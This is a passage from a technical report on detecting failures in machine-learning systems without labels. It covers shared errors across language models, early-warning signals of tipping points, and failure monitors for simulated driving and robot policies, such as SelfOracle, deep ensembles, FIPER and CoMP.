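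Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals, using a model that predicts death within 14 days. They trained the model on data from before mid-2017 and tracked it in half-year steps until 2021. Its performance barely changed, and D3M kept its false alarm rate low with α at 5%. On the project's web page, they report that monitors measuring the distance between old and new data raised many alarms over the same period. This is good evidence that D3M can avoid false alarms on a harmless shift that sets off other monitors.

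To simulate a harmful shift, they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.8% died, and mixed in patients over 85, of whom 7.8% died. D3M raised alarms more often as the share of older patients rose. But the other monitors also detected this change, so the test doesn't show that D3M is better at finding real failures.

### Comparing with a model trained on other data

D3M's alternative answers all come from one network trained on one set of data, and a model trained on different data might not have the same gaps. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents FRAP, which compares an image classifier with a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data for general use. The main choice of foundation model is CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions.

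CLIP's raw probabilities are nearly equal for every class, even when its top answer is right, so FRAP first adjusts CLIP's temperature to bring its probabilities as close as possible to the classifier's across the new images. It then averages the two models' probabilities for each image, giving more weight to the more confident model, and scores how well the classifier matches this average.

Suppose the classifier gives a photograph a 90% chance of showing a crow and 10% a gull, while CLIP gives 20% and 80%. The weights are 0.9/1.7 for the classifier and 0.8/1.7 for CLIP, so the weighted average is 57% crow and 43% gull. The score is 0.9 × 0.57 + 0.1 × 0.43, or 0.56. If CLIP had given 80% to "crow" instead, the score would have been 0.78. FRAP counts an image as an error if its score falls below a threshold, which is set on old labelled data as in ATC.

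Over 18 tests, FRAP's estimates of the error rate were off by an average of 6.53 percentage points. The next best method, COTT, which uses optimal transport, was nearly as accurate at 6.72, while ATC was off by about 8.5 and the disagreement of two similar networks by 14.87. FRAP did best on new photographs for CIFAR-10, where it was off by 2.14 points. On handwritten digits it was off by 12.42 points, while average confidence was off by only 1.97. Garg and colleagues found the reverse for average confidence on digits, so the ranking of methods seems to depend heavily on how researchers train and test the networks.

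Li, Zhao and colleagues also replaced the second model, CLIP, with random probabilities, which raised the average error by only about 1.5 points, to 8.10. Much of FRAP's accuracy therefore seems to come from the classifier's own confidence and the threshold. Treating CLIP's answers as correct gave a larger error of 10.32 points.

### When both models are wrong

Disagreement between models cannot reveal a mistake that they all make. If every crow in the training photographs was black, networks trained on those photographs may all label a white crow as a gull.

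Models from different companies often share mistakes too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when language models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. It also found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, so this problem may get worse as models improve.

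Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured the problem with 15 language models from five families, which judged whether statements were true. If the models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false statements, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false statements. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same 4% of them. With an error correlation of 0.36, that overlap rises to 9.8%. Replacing one model with an equally accurate one from another family might lower the correlation to 0.26, but the overlap would still be 8.2%. Replacing it with a model that accepts only 10% of false statements would reduce the overlap to 6.3%, even if the correlation stayed at 0.36.

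The measured benefit of mixing families was even smaller. Gorbett and colleagues used small classifiers called probes to read each model's judgements from its internal activity. With one type of probe, the correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family, but the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower for mixed pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another type, mixed pairs also had a lower correlation, but the share was higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. For an engineer choosing a second model, its accuracy therefore probably matters more than who made it.

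### What a second language model can still catch

A second model can still expose many errors that the first model's own confidence would miss. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one language model answer a question and another read the answer. They then measured how improbable the second model found each token, a word or part of a word:

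surprise = exp(−average of log p)

where p is the probability that the second model gives each token. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the surprise is 10. In one example, a Llama model confidently gave 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and a Qwen model gave that answer a low probability.

On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the second model's surprise had an average AUROC of 0.73 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. With OLMo-7B answering and Qwen-7B reading, the AUROC rose from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.90. The second model did not have to be much better than the first, since the gap in accuracy between them had almost no correlation with the result on MMLU. On trivia questions, however, the first model's uncertainty was sometimes the better signal. The models were small,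 with at most eight billion parameters, and surprise may work less well for today's best models if they share more of their errors.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which covers testing language models for particular applications, treats agreement between models as weak evidence that an answer is right, but disagreement as a strong reason to check it. Its test system had accepted a faulty translation, and nobody noticed until a second model, tried because of its cost, gave a different result.

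Some shared errors can be detected without labels, even when the models agree. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite statements, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger" in place of "smaller". Exactly one statement in each pair is true, so if two models each accept both statements, they have made the same mistake. If this happens for 6 pairs in 100, the two models share errors on at least 6% of the pairs.

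The true figure may be higher, because both models may also accept the false statement and reject the true one, which looks like a correct answer. When Gorbett and colleagues compared the models' text answers, up to 37% of the statements that both models accepted were false, and the check could show without labels that at least 11% were false. The check finds fewer errors in models that rarely contradict themselves, even if they are often wrong.

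Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector on labelled examples to pick out the false statements among those that two models accept. Its AUROC was 0.82 on the kinds of statement it was trained on, but fell to 0.64–0.66 on new datasets.

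## Does rising variance over time come before a sudden failure?

Engineers can also track one reading from one system and check whether it has started to fluctuate more. This variance over time is different from the spread of answers across several models. Its use as a warning comes largely from ecology and climate science, where researchers often have only one system to observe, such as a lake or the Earth's climate.

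### Critical slowing down

*Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) sets out the theory. Some systems have a tipping point, a threshold at which a small change in conditions sends the system into a very different state. A clear lake, for example, may turn murky. The average state may hardly change beforehand, so it gives little warning. But as the system nears the threshold, it takes longer to recover from small disturbances, which researchers call critical slowing down.

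Scheffer and colleagues illustrate it with the equation

dx/dt = c(x − a)(x − b)

where dx/dt is the speed at which the state x changes, c is a positive constant and a is less than b. The system rests at a. If something pushes it a little way from a, it returns, but if something pushes it past b, it runs away. Close to a, a small displacement shrinks at the rate c(b − a). Halving the distance between the resting point and the edge therefore halves the speed of recovery, which reaches zero when the two points meet.

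To see why slow recovery raises the variance, imagine a robot that follows a painted line. Let x(t) be its distance from the line in centimetres at second t, positive to the right and negative to the left. Then

x(t+1) = r x(t) + noise

where r is the share of the distance that remains after one second of steering. The noise is a random bump from the floor, with a mean of zero and a variance of s².

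Multiplying a set of numbers by r multiplies their variance by r², and an independent bump adds s². If the robot has been running long enough for its variance, V, to settle, V must be the same from one second to the next:

V = r²V + s², so V = s²/(1 − r²)

The table shows what happens as the steering gets weaker while the bumps stay the same.

| r | Distance corrected per second | Time to halve a deviation | Variance, as a multiple of s² |
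|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 1 s | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 6.6 s | 5.26 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 13.5 s | 10.26 |

The effect of each bump now lasts longer, so new bumps arrive before the robot has recovered and the effects add up. Consecutive readings also become more alike. The correlation between each reading and the next, called lag-1 autocorrelation, equals r in this model, so it should rise along with the variance.

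Researchers subtract any slow trend from the readings, compute the variance in a window that moves along the series, and check whether that variance tends to rise. They usually measure this tendency with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of values. If the variance in five successive windows is 1.2, 1.5, 1.4, 2.0 and 2.6, the later value is higher in nine of the ten pairs and lower in one, so τ is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. τ ranges from −1 for a steady fall to 1 for a steady rise.

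Detecting a rise in variance takes a lot of data, and more as the risk of failure grows. With 100 readings, the standard error of the estimated variance is about 18% of the true value when the correlation between successive readings, r, is 0.5, but about 44% when r is 0.9, because readings that resemble each other carry less information.

### When the theory applies

The theory needs a system that stays near a resting point while something slowly weakens its recovery. The weakening must be slow compared with the recovery itself, or the fluctuations won't have time to grow. Many sudden failures don't fit this description:

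- **Outside shocks.** Someone kicks the robot off its line. Its steering was fine until then, so there was nothing to detect.
- **Chance jumps.** Several bumps in a row happen to push the robot the same way, although r has not changed.
- **Fast changes.** A steering motor breaks within a second, before the readings can show any slowing.

The theory also assumes that the noise stays the same. If the robot moves to a rougher floor and s doubles, the variance quadruples even though the steering works as well as before. It is more dangerous when a drop in noise hides weaker steering. If the steering weakens from r = 0.5 to r = 0.9 while the robot moves to a floor with bumps half the size, the variance barely changes, going from 1.33 to 1.32 times the original s². Autocorrelation would stay the same in the first case and rise in the second, so it is worth tracking along with the variance.

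Even a real tipping point can arrive without the usual warning signs, as Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013) found in fairly simple ecological models in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*. Whether a variable shows the signs depends on the direction of the system's eigenvectors, the combinations of variables that recover together, so someone watching the wrong variable may see no warning.

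A system can also slow down with no tipping point ahead. Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, ran a simple model of the Atlantic's overturning circulation twice, each time adding more and more fresh water. The circulation changed abruptly when feedback was strong, and smoothly and reversibly when it was weak. Variance and autocorrelation rose significantly in both runs. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show the signals but never tip.

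Changes in record-keeping can also produce a false signal. Rietkerk and colleagues generated pure noise and interpolated it from more and more data points over time, and this alone produced a significant rise in variance. The same could happen if a robot's operator switched its log from one-minute averages to single readings. Averaging removes much of the noise, so the variance would jump on the day of the switch.

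### The selection fallacy

Much of the early evidence came from records of systems that had already collapsed. Researchers would find an abrupt change, look at the data just before it and report that variance or autocorrelation had risen.

*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) shows how rising variance can mislead. Boettiger and Hastings simulated an animal population that breeds poorly when it is small, so it dies out if it falls below a certain size. They kept every condition constant, so the population was never approaching a tipping point and any collapse happened by chance.

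The population collapsed in 266 simulations. For each of these, Boettiger and Hastings took 500 readings from before the collapse, while the population was still above the threshold, and computed Kendall's τ for variance and autocorrelation. Many of the τ values were much higher than those from the full set of simulations. A researcher who had only the collapsed cases would have concluded that the signals worked. The same effect appeared in a second model with different equations.

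A stable system pulls itself back, so it can cross the failure threshold by chance only through a quick run of steps in the same direction. Suppose a line-following robot fails if it strays 7 cm from the line. Early in an unlucky run, its readings might be 1, −1, 0, 1, −1 and 0, with a variance of 0.67. Just before the failure, they might be 0, 1, −1, 2, 4 and 6, with a variance of 5.67. The variance has risen more than eightfold, even though neither the steering nor the floor has changed.

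The prosecutor's fallacy in the title comes from a 1968 court case in California. A mathematician testified that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching a description of the culprit, and the lower court convicted a man who matched. But in a city of millions, several innocent people might match. The fallacy is to treat the chance that an innocent person fits the evidence as the chance that a person who fits it is innocent. Similarly, a stable system rarely jumps by chance, but a researcher who searches long records for jumps will pick out the rare cases when one did.

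Boettiger and Hastings argue that the collapse of these populations doesn't show the warning was right, because at the time of the warning they were still more likely to recover than to collapse. Their follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), adds that any unusually large excursion raises the variance, whether or not a collapse follows. An alarm based on variance would therefore also have gone off for near misses.

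Cutting off the last part of each record would remove the false signal, but nobody knows where to cut, and an early cut would also weaken any real signal. Boettiger and Hastings had more success with a stricter test. They fitted a model with a parameter for movement towards a tipping point, and its estimate did not differ from zero in any of the 266 cases. They caution that this method may also be subject to the bias. Repeated experiments avoid the bias because the researchers keep every run, including those in which nothing happened.

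### Tests with a comparison group

A whole-lake experiment gives some of the best evidence for the theory. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. The signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing. The evidence is strong, but it comes from one lake in which the researchers caused the kind of slow change that the theory requires.

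Results from larger comparisons are much weaker. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) examined plankton records from nine lakes, and classified 44 series as leading up to a tipping point and 242 as not. The best type of method, which combined several species, classified an estimated 71% of yearly series correctly (95% interval 47% to 87%), so it may have been no better than guessing. The classic method, which tracks variance and similar measures in a moving window, classified 29% correctly.

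O'Brien and colleagues gave the methods an advantage by choosing the data processing that worked best on the lakes that tipped. But the classification of which lakes had tipped was a best guess from observational data, so some of the methods' apparent mistakes may have been correct.

Jarvis-Cross, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had a clearer ground truth in *Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic*, which analysed an experiment on eight populations of water fleas exposed to a parasite. Four populations stayed at 10°C, which is too cold for an epidemic. The other four warmed by half a degree every 15 days and passed the epidemic threshold, 12°C, on day 60. The researchers looked for ten signals in the first 60 days and found them almost as often in the cold populations as in the warmed ones.

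However, the researchers sampled the fleas only every three days, so each 15-day window held about five readings, far too few for a good estimate of variance. The study shows that the signals can be useless with this little data, but not that they would fail with more.

### Classifiers trained on simulated tipping points

Variance and autocorrelation each reduce a time series to one number, so a neural network might detect patterns that they miss. But far too few real collapses have been recorded to train one. In *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points*, Bury, Sujith and colleagues (2021) therefore trained a classifier entirely on simulations. They relied on a mathematical result that even complicated systems behave in one of a few simple ways as they approach a tipping point. If so, a classifier that has learned these patterns should recognise them in systems it has never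 seen.

Bury and colleagues generated random pairs of equations, each describing how two quantities affect each other. They searched these for three kinds of bifurcation, a point at which a system's behaviour changes in kind:

- At a **fold**, the system jumps to a different state and is hard to bring back.
- At a **Hopf** bifurcation, it begins to oscillate.
- At a **transcritical** bifurcation, it usually changes smoothly.

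For each bifurcation, they ran one simulation that moved slowly towards it and one in which conditions stayed fixed, adding random noise to both. They kept only the readings from before any transition. This gave 500,000 series of 500 readings each and 200,000 series of 1,500. The network learned to label each series as one of the three bifurcations or as "no transition". On simulations it had not seen, it reached an F1 score of 84.2% for the short series and 88.2% for the long ones.

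They then tested it on three mathematical models from ecology and epidemiology and on three sets of real records. The records covered episodes in which the Mediterranean lost its oxygen, seven abrupt climate changes, and a laboratory tube containing a heated wire mesh, where the air starts to oscillate loudly as the voltage rises.

The classifier clearly had a higher AUROC than both variance and autocorrelation in six of eight comparisons. On the climate records, it did about as well as autocorrelation, and both did better than variance, which fell before several of the transitions. All three methods were close to chance in the remaining comparison, which used the number of infected people in a disease model. The classifier also usually predicted the right kind of bifurcation.

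This is an impressive result for a network trained without real records, but the test was easier than real monitoring would be. Bury and colleagues chose the real records because earlier researchers had argued that they showed slowing down. Also, most of the "no transition" cases were artificial, and only the tube provided real recordings of a stable system. For the Mediterranean and the climate, the team fitted the equation x(t+1) = r x(t) + noise to the first fifth of each record and used it to generate stable series. These series had constant noise and no changes in measurement, so they lacked some of the main causes of false alarms.

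Dablander and Bury later reported that the classifier depends on how researchers remove the slow trend from the data. Bauch and Anand, who had both worked on the original study, accepted in *Reply to Dablander and Bury* (2022) that the network had learned features of the particular trend filter as well as features of bifurcations. They advise using the same filter in training and application. If a user changed the filter, the predictions would get worse without any error message.

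Deb, Sidheekh and colleagues (2022) reported in *Machine learning methods trained on simple models can predict critical transitions* that EWSNet, a similar network also trained on simulations, reliably predicted real transitions. It did badly on the lakes. When O'Brien and colleagues applied one version to the monthly lake data, it recognised an estimated 92% of the series that led to a tipping point but only 20% of those that did not, so it raised an alarm for most series of both kinds. A version trained on rescaled data recognised only 12% of the series that led to a tipping point and 77% of those that did not. O'Brien and colleagues had not adapted the network to each lake, as its developers recommend, which may explain some of the failure. But adapting it requires a good simulation of the particular lake, and an engineer who could build one might not need the network.

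Grohganz, Bury and colleagues (2026), in *An Earth system deep learning classifier for tipping point detection*, trained a new network on the 2021 simulations to tell folds from stable series. Its F1 scores were 85.5% on short series and 87.4% on long ones, about the same as the original. They also gave it 100 simulated transcritical series, a kind it had not been trained on. It labelled 76% of them as folds, so it would often have predicted a sudden collapse where a gradual change was coming. An extra check for unfamiliar data reduced such mistakes to about a third, but also rejected about a third of the real folds.

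The answer could also depend on how much of the record the network saw. For a burst of global warming 56 million years ago, the version for long series gave a 99% probability of a fold, based on the carbon record. The version for short series, which saw only the last 500 readings, gave an 87% probability of no fold. The extra check rejected the fold prediction. Nobody knows for certain which version is right, because the event happened once and has no label.

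### Which AI systems could slow down?

All of this evidence comes from lakes, climates, laboratory experiments and mathematical models. Whether it applies to an AI system depends first on whether the system experiences disturbances that it must recover from.

A fixed image classifier handles each picture separately, so it has no r that could rise. If its confidence starts to swing more widely, the pictures have probably become more varied. This may be worth investigating as a distribution shift, but critical slowing down gives no reason to expect a collapse. Critical slowing down is also a poor fit for a fault such as the failed database join at the music-streaming service, because the fault happens all at once.

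Systems that act on their own earlier results are better candidates for this kind of warning. A robot or a self-driving car constantly corrects its own deviations, and wear or a growing delay could gradually weaken those corrections. The signs may differ from those in a lake, because a robot that overcorrects swings from one side of the line to the other, which makes r negative. Going from r = −0.5 to r = −0.9 raises the variance from 1.33 to 5.26 times s², the same increase as going from 0.5 to 0.9, but autocorrelation falls instead of rising. Bury and colleagues saw the same pattern before the Hopf bifurcation in their predator–prey model.

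Engineers also have an advantage over ecologists because they can repeat the failure. In a simulator, they could gradually weaken the steering in 100 runs and leave it alone in another 100, with both smooth and rough floors in each group. If they kept every run, including those where the robot left the line by chance, they could measure how often rising variance came before a failure and how often no failure followed.

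Engineers may not need variance. Scheffer and colleagues point out that the most direct sign of slowing down is slower recovery from a small, deliberate push, which is rarely practical in nature but easy with a robot. If engineers move the robot 8 cm off its line, after three seconds it will on average be 1 cm away when r is 0.5 and 5.8 cm away when r is 0.9. A bumpy floor makes single trials less precise but does not change these averages, so a few repeated pushes can distinguish weak steering from the effect of the floor.

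## Do the signals come early enough in simulated driving and robotics?

A car travelling at 30 mph covers about 13 metres a second, so an alarm one second before it leaves the road gives it 13 metres to recover, and an alarm three seconds before gives it 40. Most of the evidence on lead time comes from simulators, where researchers can let a crash happen and then check the earlier signals.

### SelfOracle and the weather

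SelfOracle, which Stocco and Calzana presented in 2019, reconstructs the camera images and raises an alarm when the reconstruction error is high. The error tends to be high in rain, snow or darkness if SelfOracle was trained on images taken in sunshine. The monitor averages the error over the last few frames before comparing it with a threshold, so a single odd frame is less likely to set off the alarm.

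The test contained 526 windows that led to a crash or a departure from the road. The best version of SelfOracle raised an alarm in 405 of them, or 77%, each time more than four seconds before the crash or departure. DeepRoad, an older monitor that compares each image with a sample of the training images, detected 33%.

The looser threshold caught 77% of failures, with a false alarm rate of 4.6% in sunshine rather than the 1% given in the paper's introduction. The stricter threshold, which had a target false alarm rate of 1%, caught 56% of failures.

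In bad weather and darkness, most alarms were false at both thresholds. The looser threshold gave 1,027 false alarms and 405 correct ones, so 72% of its alarms came when the car was coping with the conditions.

The claim of a six-second warning also needs qualifying. Stocco and Calzana repeated the test with longer gaps between the alarm and the failure, up to about six seconds, and the predictions hardly got worse. This is odd, because a sign of an approaching crash should get stronger as the crash gets closer. They attribute the result to the simulated weather, which built up gradually, so the images were already unfamiliar long before the car left the road. SelfOracle had therefore mostly detected bad weather. An operator can use that information to slow the car down, but it gives little idea of whether or when the car will fail.

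### Disagreement about the steering angle

Grewal and colleagues tested signals from driving models instead of from the images alone. They used DAVE-2, a small Nvidia network that turns a camera image into a steering angle. Unlike a classifier, DAVE-2 gives no probability with its answer, so the researchers had to measure uncertainty another way.

One way is a deep ensemble, which consists of several copies of the network trained with different random seeds. The engineers show all of them the same image and compute the variance of their steering angles. An invented example with five copies:

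| Image | Five steering angles | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny road | 1°, 2°, 2°, 2°, 3° | 2° | 0.4 |
| Snow at night | −6°, 1°, 2°, 4°, 9° | 2° | 23.6 |

The average angle is the same in both rows, so only the variance shows that the copies disagree about the snowy road.

The other way, called Monte Carlo dropout, needs only one network. The engineers run it many times on the same image, switching off a random 5% or so of its units each time, and compute the variance of the results.

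Grewal and colleagues compared both with SelfOracle and with ThirdEye, a monitor based on attention maps. These maps show which parts of an image the driving model relies on, and the monitor's score depends on how the map changes. The comparison used recordings from three sets of simulations, with 265 failures in total:

- **Extreme weather:** 21 laps with darkness, rain, snow, fog or a combination of these.
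- **Moderate weather:** 30 laps with milder rain, fog or snow and no large changes in brightness.
- **Defective models:** drives in ordinary sunshine by models with faults such as poor training.

For each failure, the researchers checked whether the highest score in a one-second window had passed the threshold one, two or three seconds before it. Three seconds is the most useful warning time, because earlier work in the same simulator found that this was enough time to avoid a failure at 30 mph.

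They summarised the results with the F3 score, which combines precision and recall but gives much more weight to recall:

F3 = 10 × precision × recall / (9 × precision + recall)

A monitor with 42% precision and 100% recall scores 88, whereas one with 100% precision and 42% recall scores only 45.

Each cell below gives precision, recall and F3, in that order, averaged over the three sets of simulations. All figures are percentages.

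| Signal | 1 second before | 2 seconds before | 3 seconds before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 models | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 99 / 99 | 89 / 84 / 84 |
| Ensemble of 5 models | 81 / 100 / 96 | 81 / 97 / 93 | 71 / 84 / 80 |
| Dropout, 32 runs per image | 39 / 98 / 81 | 38 / 95 / 79 | 34 / 83 / 69 |
| SelfOracle | 67 / 94 / 89 | 60 / 79 / 75 | 53 / 64 / 61 |
| Attention maps | 25 / 93 / 69 | 25 / 89 / 66 | 24 / 82 / 62 |

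The ensemble of 50 was the best, with an average F3 of 94 over the three lead times. Dropout averaged 76, about the same as SelfOracle at 75. Dropout caught most failures but raised far more false alarms than the ensembles.

The averages don't show how much recall depended on the weather. In extreme weather, the ensemble of 50 caught every failure at all three lead times. In moderate weather, it caught every failure at one and two seconds but only 70% at three, which is when the car needed the alarm. The perfect result in extreme weather may have the same cause as SelfOracle's six-second warning, because heavy snow at night could keep the variance high for much of the lap. Moderate weather is probably the better test of whether the signal rises before a failure.

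Small ensembles are also weak in extreme weather. With five or ten models, recall was still 100%, but precision was only 42% to 43%, compared with 72% for SelfOracle, and average F3 was 87, compared with 92. The paper's claim that ensembles beat SelfOracle under all conditions therefore holds for the 50-model version but not for the smaller ones.

These results are probably somewhat optimistic for every method, because Grewal and colleagues report each one at the threshold that worked best in the test, which engineers could not know in advance. It is also unclear how they counted false alarms. They describe counting them in sunny drives, but later say that they measured precision in abnormal conditions. If the count covers only sunny drives, it leaves out SelfOracle's biggest problem, false alarms in rain that the car could handle.

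The ensembles ran fast enough. Five models took 2.5 milliseconds per image and 50 took 17.7, compared with 12.8 for SelfOracle. But each copy of DAVE-2 takes up less than 5 megabytes. Modern robot control models can have billions of weights, so running several copies of one would take much more memory and computation.

### Defective models in good weather

SelfOracle's recall of 57% for defective models, which failed in familiar sunshine, is an average of very different results:

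| Recall for defective models | 1 second before | 2 seconds before | 3 seconds before |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 82% | 49% | 41% |
| Attention maps | 99% | 97% | 91% |
| Ensemble of 50 models | 100% | 97% | 81% |

SelfOracle probably did well one second before failure because the car was already close to the edge of the road, where the view is unusual. The car had 13 metres left by then. The attention maps detected the most failures three seconds before, but only 41% of their alarms were correct, compared with 94% for the ensemble.

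The ensemble's strong result may not carry over to a company's own cars. Grewal and colleagues scored images recorded while a faulty model was steering, using driving models that they had trained themselves. They kept only models that could drive several laps without a mistake. A company that trains its driving model on poor data would probably train the rest of its ensemble on the same data, so the models could agree on the wrong steering angle.

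### When variance misleads

Variance works fairly well for lane keeping because a stretch of road usually has only one sensible steering angle. But robots that handle objects often have several good choices, such as going round a vase on either side or picking up any of three blocks first.

Many such robots learn from human demonstrations. Their control program, called a policy, is generative. It turns random numbers into a movement, so the same camera image can lead to different movements. An engineer can generate several movements for one image and see how much they differ.

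Suppose a robot must get past a vase, and an engineer draws ten sideways movements from its policy, in centimetres. Negative numbers mean left.

| Situation | Ten movements | Variance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | five of −10, five of 10 | 100 | 1.0 bit |
| Unfamiliar | −10, −8, −6, −4, −2, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 44 | 3.3 bits |

Every movement avoids the vase in the familiar situation, but the smaller movements in the unfamiliar one would knock it over. The variance is more than twice as high in the familiar situation because the movements to the left and right are far apart. An alarm based on variance would therefore go off in the familiar situation, where the vase is safe, instead of the unfamiliar one.

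Unlike variance, entropy ignores how far apart the movements are and depends only on how the policy spreads them over the different choices. The engineer sorts the movements into bins, here 2 cm wide, and computes

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of movements in each bin. Two bins with half the movements each give 1 bit, and ten bins with a tenth each give 3.3 bits.

Entropy can also mislead, because it can be high when a policy is working well. In one of Römer and colleagues' tasks, a robot could stack three blocks in six acceptable orders. If a policy chose evenly among six precise movements, the entropy would be 2.6 bits even though all six were good. A policy trained on demonstrations by people with different habits can also vary its movements for a while during a successful attempt.

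### FIPER: two signals at once

For this reason, Römer and colleagues' monitor, FIPER, raises an alarm only when entropy is high and the robot's observations are unfamiliar.

The policy plans a short sequence of movements, carries out the first few and plans again. At each planning step, FIPER draws a batch of alternative plans and adds up the entropy over all the future positions in them. To measure unfamiliarity, it uses two small networks, one with fixed random weights and one trained to copy the first one's outputs on observations from successful runs. The score is the difference between their outputs, which is small for observations similar to those from successful runs and larger for unfamiliar ones.

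FIPER adds up each score over a recent window of time. Some earlier monitors added up the scores from the start of the attempt. Failed attempts usually run until the time limit, while successful ones end sooner, so failures had higher totals partly because they lasted longer. This made those monitors accurate but late. Using only the latest score caused false alarms in most successful attempts, because isolated odd moments were enough to set off the alarm.

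Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object into place) and two physical ones (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair). They caused failures by changing things like the size of the blocks or the starting position of the rope. On average, FIPER detected 91% of failures and raised no alarm in 65% of successful attempts, for a balanced accuracy (the mean of the two) of 78%. Its correct alarms came, on average, 30% of the way through the time allowed.

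The best earlier method in the comparison had a balanced accuracy of 69% and raised alarms after 35% of the time had passed. Entropy alone reached 74% and raised them after 25%. Also requiring the second signal improved accuracy by four points over entropy alone, but delayed the alarm slightly.

The table extends the earlier comparison of moving and fixed thresholds to an alarm that needs only one of the two signals.

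| Alarm condition | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals high | Moving | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both signals high | Fixed | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Either signal high | Fixed | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either signal high | Moving | 100% | 95% | 2% |

The alarm in the last row goes off almost as soon as the robot starts, whether or not the attempt later fails, so it catches every failure very early but is useless. The version with either signal and a fixed threshold is more reasonable, and Römer and colleagues suggest it for robots that could hurt people or break expensive things. It would still interrupt more than half of all successful attempts.

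FIPER's balanced accuracy was higher on the physical tasks (85% for the rope and 96% for the chair) than in simulation (66% to 73%), even though the researchers had only ten successful runs of each physical task to set the thresholds. This is encouraging, but with only two physical tasks, the difference could easily come from the tasks themselves. The researchers also chose the window length and type of threshold that worked best across these same five tasks.

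Even an alarm at 30% of the time allowed may come too late for the robot to avoid the mistake. If a robot drops a block at 20% and spends the rest of the attempt trying to pick it up, an alarm at 30% can't prevent the drop. To measure lead time, the researchers would have to mark when each attempt went wrong.

### Varying the model instead of the movement

Variance can still be useful if it comes from small changes to the policy. In the vase example, the movements differ because each starts from different random numbers. An engineer can instead keep the random numbers the same and compare slightly different policies. In a familiar situation, these policies should all go left or all go right. If they produce very different movements, the training data probably didn't determine what to do.

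The obvious way to get several policies is to train an ensemble, but this is expensive for large ones. Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Moment Propagation*, present CoMP, which estimates the variance from a single trained policy. It works in three steps:

1. Put a bell curve around each weight in the policy's last layer, to represent other values that would also fit the training data. The curve is wide where the data say little about the weight.
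2. Follow how this uncertainty spreads as the policy turns its random numbers into a movement, which it does in a series of small steps.
3. Use the variance of the total planned movement as the warning score.

The second step is where an earlier method, BayesDiff, goes wrong. Suppose a single uncertain weight, θ, sets the speed at which the movement takes shape, and its variance is σ². The policy takes T steps, each of length 1/T. The same weight acts at every step, so the final movement is θ and its variance is σ². BayesDiff treats the weight as if the policy drew a new value at each step. The errors then partly cancel out, and the variance is

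T × (σ²/T²) = σ²/T

With 10 steps, the estimate is a tenth of the true variance, and with 50 steps it is a fiftieth. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues proved that a limit of this kind applies to BayesDiff in general, so using more steps makes the policy look more certain. CoMP avoids the problem by tracking how the unfinished movement depends on the weights. On three simulated tasks with 50 steps, BayesDiff recovered between 6% and 23% of the variance measured by sampling thousands of sets of weights, while CoMP came within 0.2% of it.

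The more accurate variance improved failure detection, but the gain over the best alternative was small. All the tests were in simulation. On nine household tasks from LIBERO-90, a standard robot benchmark, the better version of CoMP reached a balanced accuracy of 79.4%, and its correct alarms came 47% of the way through the time allowed. BayesDiff reached at most 66.4%, and the best alternative, which measures entropy across sampled sets of weights, reached 77.0%. On three simpler tasks, CoMP reached an accuracy of 77.3%, but two methods that used a pair of separately trained policies reached 82.5% and 83.1%. A second policy is therefore still useful if engineers have the resources to train one.

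CoMP is also too slow for most moving robots. It took 1.85 seconds per decision with π0.5, a widely used robot model, on a powerful graphics processor. Even the fastest method in the comparison took half a second. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues consider the delay acceptable where a missed failure would be worse than a slow robot, but they describe real-time estimation as an open problem. The published alarm times come from recorded runs and exclude the time needed to compute the score.

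The researchers also looked for a much earlier warning, before the robot moves. They gave a simulated robot the same ten scenes with specific, ordinary or vague instructions. For example, "Put the fruit in the bowl" replaced a sentence that named the yellow banana and the red bowl. The robot succeeded less often as the instructions got vaguer, but the variance hardly changed. When the researchers added the policy's own summary of the images and instruction to the calculation, the variance at the first decision did rise as the instructions got vaguer. A robot could use this signal to ask for a clearer instruction, but the test compares averages and doesn't show how well the signal identifies individual failures.

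### Predicting the result of a planned movement

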